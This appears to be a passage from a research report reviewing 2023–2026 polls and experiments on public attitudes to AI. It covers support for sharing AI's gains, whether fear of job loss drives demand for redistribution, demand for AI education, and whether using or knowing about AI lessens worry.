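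Some of the wording favours the more popular side. Few people would choose to let companies "profit while eliminating jobs", and "good-paying jobs" sound attractive when no cost is given. The tax question presupposes the programme, so it measures which tax people prefer, not how many want a new one. Still, Trump and Harris voters both preferred jobs to income support, by 51% to 13% and 57% to 21% respectively.

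Cash did much better in a July snap poll by Just Capital, an American organisation that promotes responsible business. *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that 65% of respondents said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Almost every group's first choice for sharing that wealth was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. The youngest respondents leaned towards ownership stakes instead, which fits Verasight's finding that 81% of adults under 30 supported the stock transfer when the question didn't name Sanders.

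Both results can be right. Just Capital asked how to share wealth among everyone, and the alternatives it describes include shares and retraining but not new jobs. Blue Rose asked how to protect people from losing work. The same person might want jobs for people who are laid off and a yearly payment for everyone.

Neither poll measures support for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone that is large enough to live on. The direct support Blue Rose asked about could go only to people in need, and the benefit Just Capital asked about could be only $50 a year. Not all campaigners for a more equal economy want a basic income. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collaborative doesn't see it as the answer, but thinks a public stake in AI companies could be "part of a solution", according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse*.

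A larger project tested whether support survives criticism. CSAIP, an organisation that develops policies for sharing AI's gains, worked with Blue Rose to survey 56,000 people about 79 economic policies. Respondents read a short argument for and against a policy, then had to support or oppose it. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 of the 79 had more supporters than opponents. For the top dozen, support exceeded opposition by at least 40 points, so each had at least 70% support. Policies on jobs and training were more popular than those on taxes, income support or ownership.

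Mentioning AI doesn't seem to make a policy popular. CSAIP reports that 31 of the 48 policies that directly mention AI had majority support. That leaves majority support for 30 of the 31 policies that don't. The two groups contain different policies, and the ones without AI may simply be more familiar. But the result is a reason not to read support for a safety net as a response to AI, since many people would want one anyway.

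### How companies would spend the gains

In the April 2026 round of its quarterly survey, Just Capital asked the public, investors and corporate leaders to pick their top three priorities for AI-driven profits. Corporate leaders most often chose research and development (72%) and returns to shareholders (54%), while the public most often chose reinvestment in the workforce (63%) and lower prices for customers (57%), according to Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026).

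Investors' views on workers were closer to the public's than to the leaders'. Two-thirds of investors (67%) chose the workforce, while 48% chose research and 46% chose shareholder returns, even though they would receive those returns. They may think a company with well-trained staff will earn more in the long run. "Reinvestment in the workforce" can mean training as well as higher pay, so investors who chose it may not want profits to go into wages.

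The groups disagree more about money for people who lose their jobs. Among the public, 58% thought companies should spend more than 5% of their AI investment, excluding infrastructure, on supporting workers displaced by AI, compared with 43% of investors and 17% of corporate leaders. While 64% of the public called advance notice of AI-driven workforce changes critical, only 27% of leaders said their companies gave it. Just Capital suggests that most companies haven't cut enough jobs to need such measures yet, and only 19% of leaders reported significant cuts.

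Just Capital also reports that leaders are becoming more generous, but the change may be sampling error. The share who put lower prices in their top three rose from 29% in January to 40% in April. Only 105 leaders took part in April, and if the January sample was about as large, the margin of error on the change is around 13 points. The 41-point gap between the public and leaders on displaced workers is much less likely to be sampling error.

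Harris Poll interviewed the 1,000 adults in this survey but accepted only people who used AI or had some interest in it, which excluded about a fifth of those it approached. This probably explains why 70% of respondents expected AI to be good for society within five years, far more than in most national polls. The people left out may be even keener on making companies pay, but we can't tell from this survey.

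### Insurance against losing a job

Political scientists have a simple theory of why job losses should increase support for redistribution. People at risk want insurance, and the welfare state provides it. Suppose a worker pays a tax $t$ every year and receives a benefit $b$ after losing a job, which happens with probability $p$. The scheme pays off on average if

$$pb>t.$$

With a tax of $500 and a benefit of $5,000, the break-even point is a 10% chance of losing the job. If AI raises a worker's risk from 5% to 15%, the scheme goes from a bad deal to a good one. Cautious people will want it even when their risk is somewhat below 10%, just as they insure their houses.

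For the theory to hold, AI must make people feel that their own jobs are at risk, and that feeling must make them want more support from the state.

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reviews studies that compare workers facing different levels of risk from automation. Some studies use workers' own estimates of their risk, and others use the amount of routine work in their occupation. Most find that workers at greater risk are more supportive of unemployment benefits or redistribution, though some find no link. The evidence that they want more retraining is much weaker. These comparisons can't show that the risk causes workers to support these policies, because people in routine jobs also differ from other workers in pay, education and politics.

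A British survey fits the theory less well. Green, Grant and colleagues (2025) found in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* that 24% of workers expected to lose from AI at work and 10% expected to gain. Support for redistribution was similar in the two groups, although those who expected to lose had more reason to want insurance.

### What experiments find

Early experiments, which can separate cause from correlation, gave the theory little support. In studies published in 2022, Baobao Zhang found that information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risk but not their policy preferences. In a Spanish experiment from the same year, Aina Gallego and colleagues found that such information increased support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating the people it harms.

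Reading about a risk may be less convincing than seeing the technology at work, so Haslberger and colleagues had people use ChatGPT. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments, and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

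Using ChatGPT made people more positive about AI and no more afraid of losing their jobs, but they also became more supportive of government training and placed themselves further to the left. Support for a job guarantee and for unemployment benefits rose too, though both increases were of borderline statistical significance. The result for benefits seems especially unreliable because support rose among men and fell by about as much among women, and the sample overrepresented men.

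Haslberger and colleagues think participants were worried about other people, which they call a "sociotropic" response. This is plausible, but the explanation was not part of their registered plan and they did not test it directly. The experiment is also old by AI standards. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that people may fear more for their own jobs as companies use more powerful systems.

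*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either an invented political statement about AI and automation, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, or no statement.

| Effect compared with reading nothing | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
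|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 points | +4.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 points | +5.5 points | +12.1 points |

The pessimistic statement clearly made people think about lost jobs and want politicians to act. But all three statements, including the one that promised new jobs, raised support for redistribution by similar amounts, so fear of job losses can't explain the increase. Perhaps people who think about AI for a few minutes conclude that there will be gains to share, whatever happens to employment. However, the pessimistic statement produced significantly more support for taxing robots than the optimistic one did.

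Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Massimo Anelli and others that found a similar difference using generative AI. Workers watched a language model do the most frequent core task of their occupation. Afterwards, their support for an automation tax and AI regulation changed, but support for ordinary redistribution did not.

People may also find inequality caused by AI less fair than other inequality, even if they face no risk themselves. In *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution*, Vesely and Amaris (2025) asked 750 people to choose between income distributions. The participants preferred somewhat more equal distributions when AI could account for the initial differences, but the shift was "not dramatic".

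### Why is the link so weak?

One possible reason is that few people expect to lose their own jobs. Groundwork Collaborative reports that even among American workers earning less than $50,000, only 10% told Ipsos that AI would replace their jobs. Researchers have tested this explanation more than any other. It fits the British experiment, where using ChatGPT didn't increase fear of job loss. But it can't be the full explanation, because people who expect to lose from AI want about as much redistribution as those who expect to gain.

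Personal worry is also hard to measure. In Blue Rose's March poll, 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned about losing one for any reason. The second risk includes the first, so some people were apparently reacting to the mention of AI.

Distrust of government is another possible explanation. People who doubt that the state will help them have less reason to pay for its insurance. Blue Rose found that 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, and that 67% distrusted leaders' assurances that AI wouldn't cause widespread job losses. These figures show that distrust is common, but none of the experiments described here varied it. Researchers could vary it by describing the same benefit to everyone and randomly changing who would run it.

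Workers may also blame trade or immigration for losses that technology causes. Haslberger and colleagues note that scholars have mainly used this idea to explain votes for populist parties, not views on welfare. In a partial test of the idea, Sophie Borwein and colleagues found that offshoring (moving jobs abroad) increased support for candidates who promised to protect workers, but automation and AI did not have the same effect. This doesn't show whether voters blame foreigners for jobs lost to machines. Green and colleagues found that expected winners and losers from AI differ on immigration, but that difference could have other causes.

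A preference for remedies aimed at AI itself best explains both the experiments and the polls. Workers who see a machine as the threat may want to slow it down or tax it, and may see no connection with the general level of benefits. This would explain why pessimism raises support for a robot tax but not for redistribution, and why taxes on AI profits and transfers of AI stock poll well in a country where wider redistribution divides the parties. Such measures would still move money from owners to everyone else, so survey questions only about "redistribution" could miss much of the demand for sharing AI's gains.

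That demand may not be very strong. In Battiston and colleagues' study, 43% said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% signed one.

Two newer experiments should give a clearer answer. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered in June 2026, separately measures support for general redistribution, AI regulation and taxes on capital. *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution* will use a Japanese panel of about 10,000 people to test whether people's beliefs about how many jobs are exposed to AI affect how much redistribution they want.

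## Do people want more education about AI, and does knowledge change their worry?

Most American teachers want students to learn how to use AI, but parents seem less keen on AI lessons. Fewer than a third of British workers think AI is likely to force them into a new career. People who use AI a lot tend to be more hopeful about its benefits but aren't consistently less worried about its dangers, so ignorance explains at most part of the public's unease.

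### Lessons about AI

Ipsos polled American teachers for NPR between April 27 and May 5, 2026. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, 78% thought students should learn how to use AI responsibly, but 52% said their school had given no clear guidance on AI. Hardly anyone objects to responsible use, so the wording probably made it easy to agree.

Support looks weaker in Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a July survey of 1,019 educators and 1,029 parents of schoolchildren. It asked about "AI literacy", which roughly means understanding what AI is and how to use it sensibly. Among educators, 59% thought it should be an elective course, compared with 40% of parents. Elsewhere, the report gives 40% as the share of parents who want schools to offer AI literacy as either a required or an elective course. If the 40% covers only elective courses, parents' total support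 is higher. IBM, which sells AI, paid for the survey, but a company hoping to find demand for AI lessons probably would not have wanted such a low figure.

Most parents (66%) were confident that educators were ready to teach the subject, so doubts about teachers don't seem to explain parents' lower support. They had more doubts about schools themselves. Only 16% said schools were adapting well to AI, and 20% said they had clear guidance about how schools were teaching it. Most (77%) thought parents should be involved in that teaching. Also, 84% of educators had used AI tools, compared with 65% of parents, which may make the subject seem more useful to educators.

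British parents are divided over their children's use of AI. In April 2026, King's College London asked 729 parents of children aged 11 to 29 what they had done about AI. It found that 30% had encouraged their child to learn to use AI tools, 26% had set limits on using them and 17% had discouraged any use. Fathers were much more likely than mothers to have encouraged their child to learn the tools (39% against 23%), in line with men's more positive view of AI.

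### Worry about AI in schools

Many people want to learn about AI, but a growing share fear its effect on education. In October 2026, Pew asked Americans how AI would affect several parts of national life over the next 20 years. Park reports a sharp rise in the share expecting a negative impact on K-12 education (kindergarten through high school), driven by young adults. This fits the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey from that summer, in which adults under 30 were much more likely than the oldest group to expect harm to education and skills.

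Young adults have left school recently, and many know the technology well. In Pew's February survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, according to AInauten. Among teenagers, Pew found in autumn 2023 that two-thirds had heard of ChatGPT and that 19% of those had used it for school assignments, K-12 Dive reports. That is about 13% of all teenagers ($0.67\times0.19\approx0.13$). Two years later, more than half had used a chatbot to help with schoolwork, and one in ten used one for all or most of their assignments, according to eWeek's *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows*. The 2023 figure covers only ChatGPT, but the increase is far too large for that to explain all of it.

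Teachers have become more negative as well, or at least more willing to give an opinion.

| Teachers' view of AI in education | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, autumn 2023 (more harm or more benefit) | 25% | 6% |
| Ipsos for NPR, spring 2026 (effect so far) | 40% | 9% |

Negative views outnumbered positive ones by a little over four to one in both polls. In 2023, 35% of teachers were unsure, so many of them may since have split in much the same proportions as their colleagues. The questions also differed, as the first asked about using AI tools in schools and the second about AI's effect on education.

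A teacher can want lessons about AI and still fear its effect on teaching. A school could teach pupils how chatbots work and what mistakes chatbots make, and still have them write essays by hand. In the NPR poll, at least 18% of teachers both wanted students to learn responsible use and thought AI had harmed education ($78+40-100=18$). The harm they see could be a reason to want the lessons, since pupils will use chatbots whether or not anyone teaches them how.

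The teachers' complaints support this reading. In the same poll, 57% said AI made it harder to judge what students know, and 59% said it was damaging trust between them and their students. Educators told Morning Consult that their biggest concerns were students becoming dependent on AI and using it to cheat. These worries are about students handing AI the work they are supposed to learn from. Teachers have already learned to write, so they benefit from handing over routine work, and 69% of teachers said AI had made them more efficient.

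Some of the unease may be about schools and technology in general. In *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools*, Morgan (2026) writes that public schools are under strain, with reading and maths results at historic lows. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports the NPR poll alongside an estimate that reading scores fell in 83% of school districts between 2015 and 2025. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so AI can't have caused the early part of that decline. But people who think schools are failing may be quicker to see AI as another threat.

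### Retraining

In the April survey by King's College London, 29% of British workers said they were likely to need to retrain for another career because of AI at some point in their lives, 52% said it was unlikely and 19% didn't know. More workers (38%) were worried about AI replacing their own job, so at least 9% were worried but didn't say they were likely to need to retrain.

Young workers were much more likely than older ones to expect a change of career (44% of those aged 16 to 29, against 16% of those aged 45 to 64), partly because they have more working years ahead of them. Graduates were more likely to expect one than non-graduates (36% against 24%), and were also more worried about AI replacing them.

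None of this measures demand for training directly. A worker who would welcome a short course on using AI would still answer "unlikely" if they expected to stay in the same career, while someone who expects to need a new career may dread it. In American polls, policies on jobs and training are more popular than taxes or income support, yet focus group participants often treated retraining as their own responsibility. People may support public money for training without expecting to use it themselves.

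When asked what would happen if AI took over the routine parts of jobs, 46% of employers thought their staff would be able to learn new skills, but only 22% of workers expected to do so themselves. 48% of employers were concerned about their ability to develop senior staff if AI reduces the number of junior jobs, while 44% were not. Larger firms were more likely to be concerned, with 62% of those with 1,000 or more employees saying so, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 50. Retraining courses might not solve this problem, because junior lawyers and engineers learn much of their profession by doing junior work.

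### Information about the risks

It is less clear how much people want to be informed about AI's risks. Most people in Ipsos' international survey wanted products to disclose their use of AI, but that disclosure wouldn't explain the risks. Parents who want clear guidance on AI lessons also want information, though mainly about what schools are doing.

People may need information about AI more than they ask for it. In the December 2025 survey by Enock and Margetts, between 63% and 70% of British respondents at least somewhat trusted what chatbots told them about health, legal matters, elections, climate change and public services. They trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television. The sample had unusually many chatbot users, so the true shares are probably lower. Good information about AI could still make some people more cautious, so it would be a mistake to judge a public information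 campaign by how much it reduces worry.

### Do people who use AI worry less?

In an April 2023 YouGov poll, people who used AI were more worried about extinction than people who didn't, the opposite of what we would expect if worry came from unfamiliarity. Surveys from 2026 on other subjects give different results. The table compares heavier users of AI with everyone else, or with people who don't use it. The last two rows compare British students with the whole British public. Students are a rough substitute for heavy users, since 77% of them used AI for their work or studies at least a few times a month, compared with 46% of workers.

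| Survey | Answer | Heavier users | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 63% | 37% |
| Annenberg, US, June–July 2026 | AI's impact on the country will be negative | 29% | 54% |
| King's College London, April 2026 | Worried about the economic impact of job losses | 68% | 69% |
| King's College London, April 2026 | AI is positive for humanity | 43% | 24% |

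Age explains some of the gap in the first row. Young people used AI more, and 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. Suppose for simplicity that everyone belonged to one of those two age groups, and that use itself made no difference. To produce a gap of 26 points, the share of young people would have to be

$$\frac{63-37}{60-30}\approx0.87,$$

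or 87 percentage points, higher among frequent users than among people who never used AI. The two groups can hardly have differed that much, so age probably isn't the full explanation.

Frequent users also weren't simply more anxious about everything. YouGov found that 70% of them were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, compared with 69% of non-users. Frequent users were much less likely than other Americans to be unsure about a pause in AI development. They were at least as likely to support one and more likely to oppose one. Some non-users may have seemed calm about AI causing human extinction because they hadn't thought about it.

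The 2023 result may not hold today, because frequent users were then a small group of early adopters. By February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and Pew Research Center reports that about one in four used them daily. Pollsters would have to ask the same people about AI use and extinction to find out whether the pattern still holds.

The 2026 surveys suggest that people who use AI more are more hopeful about it, but not necessarily less worried. British students were much more positive about AI than the public but just as worried about job losses. In Enock and Margetts' sample, where nearly everyone had used a chatbot, 77% were enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% were both. They also cite a 2025 survey of the British public in which only 40% had used such a system, 63% called the technology beneficial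 and 47% were concerned about it. The surveys asked different questions, but the sample with more users was both more enthusiastic and more worried.

Rising use hasn't made Americans as a whole less worried either. Chatbot use rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026. If using AI turned the typical non-user in Annenberg's survey into a typical heavy user, the national share with a negative view would have fallen by about

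$$0.16\times(54-29)=4$$

points. Pew's yearly question about AI in daily life found no such fall. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose between 2025 and 2026, after what Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* calls two years of improving attitudes. Either use changes few minds, or something else was making people more negative at the same time. Part of the difference between users and non-users must also arise because people who dislike AI avoid it.

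Young adults are the clearest example of heavy use without approval. In February, 48% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on society. Since 66% used chatbots, at least 14% of young adults both used chatbots and expected a negative effect. The same survey, summarised in Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026), found that older adults were more often unsure about AI's effects. If unfamiliarity mainly produced fear, older adults should have been more sceptical than young adults.

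People who use AI also reach different conclusions about it. Among British university students, nearly all of whom use AI, 41% of men thought it was making them better at thinking for themselves and 28% thought it was making them worse. Among women, 26% said better and 46% said worse. Few of the women who said worse can have been unfamiliar with the tools.

### What people think they know and what they know

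Researchers need to measure knowledge of AI separately from use, because using a chatbot doesn't teach people how it works or what it might do to the labour market. In most surveys, people estimate their own knowledge. In many of the countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to be mainly excited about it. In Field's study, however, people who knew more terms from AI safety tended to take catastrophic risks more seriously. People who know about AI may have read about new products or about losing control of AI, and there is no reason to expect both to affect their worry in the same way.

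Many people who are confident with technology in general still worry about AI. In Enock and Margetts' survey, 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good and 70% were worried about the risks of chatbots, so at least 59% were both confident and worried.

Factual questions are a better test. King's College London asked people what share of British workers are in jobs with tasks that AI could perform or enhance. The median guess was 35%, half the International Monetary Fund's figure of 70%. Yet most people were worried about the economic impact of job losses, and most expected widespread unemployment. Since people tended to underestimate AI's reach, exaggerated ideas of it are probably not the main cause of these fears.

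Learning the right answer could either alarm or encourage people, because the 70% includes jobs that AI would make easier or more productive. The question was also about a particular institution's estimate, which most people would have had to guess.

A second question was about the change in the number of entry-level vacancies in Britain since 2022. Only 21% of the public and 27% of students chose the correct answer, a fall of around 30%. In total, 48% of the public and 59% of students said that vacancies had fallen, but students were also more likely to say wrongly that they had risen (19% against 9%). Among the 69% of the public and 91% of students who gave an answer, 70% and 65% respectively said that vacancies had fallen. Students, who are heavy users of AI, were therefore more willing to answer but no better informed about jobs.

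These comparisons are between groups, and the published results don't show whether individuals who answered correctly worried less. The closest evidence is from the seven-country study of AI regulation. In that study, factual knowledge made little difference to how strongly people preferred safety to innovation, though preferring safety isn't the same as being worried.

### What happens when people learn more?

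Experiments are the best way to find out whether learning about AI changes worry. In one by Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT made British adults more positive about AI but no more afraid for their jobs. All of them already had ChatGPT accounts, so the result doesn't show how people who had always avoided AI would react.

Written information has had mixed effects. Headlines about existential risk slightly strengthened belief in it, while Field's warnings had no clear effect. In a study by Battiston and colleagues, optimistic and pessimistic statements had opposite effects on how often people mentioned job losses. People's views often seem to shift towards whatever they have just read, at least for a few minutes.

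None of these experiments tested whether people who understand AI judge its risks more accurately, which is the usual argument for AI education. A good course would explain how the systems work, where they fail and what experts disagree about, rather than argue for a view as headlines and political statements do. A fair test would offer such a course to a random half of a group, check what everyone had learned, and measure their worries several weeks later. It should also check whether their worries had shifted towards the risks with stronger evidence, since a fall in worry could also be a mistake.

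### Is mistrust a form of ignorance?

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers for their greatest worry, about 200 answers (5.4%) concerned poor public understanding, which ranked fifth, well ahead of existential risk. They quote one researcher who worried that people don't see that "current AI is not intelligent". This misunderstanding could make people too afraid of AI or too trusting of it.

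O'Donovan and colleagues write that scientists and policymakers have commonly blamed public mistrust of new technologies on ignorance or misunderstanding, an explanation that social research has shown to be flawed. The evidence about a new technology is usually uncertain, so people can reach different judgements without misunderstanding the science. Experts may also have money or influence at stake. On this view, explaining the technology better won't settle a disagreement about who should control it or bear its risks.

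Their survey gives this argument some support. Researchers and the British public chose the same three leading harms from a list, which would be unlikely if the public's fears were mostly confused. But only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate 2023 survey. Lack of knowledge could well explain part of that gap, because someone who has never seen a useful application of AI will find its benefits hard to imagine.

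O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that the people closest to AI are the most uncertain about it. Their comparison with the public doesn't show this, since about 4% of researchers took no position on the balance of risks and benefits, compared with about 15% of the public. The theory they draw on mainly contrasts researchers with people one step away from the research, such as managers or investors, and their survey has no such group.

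Of people's worries about AI, distrust of companies is the hardest to blame on ignorance. According to Semafor, only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In Pew's 2024 surveys, AI experts had almost as little confidence in companies as the public did, even though the experts were much more optimistic about the technology. Teaching people about AI might help them see more of its benefits, but it probably wouldn't make them trust the companies that build it.
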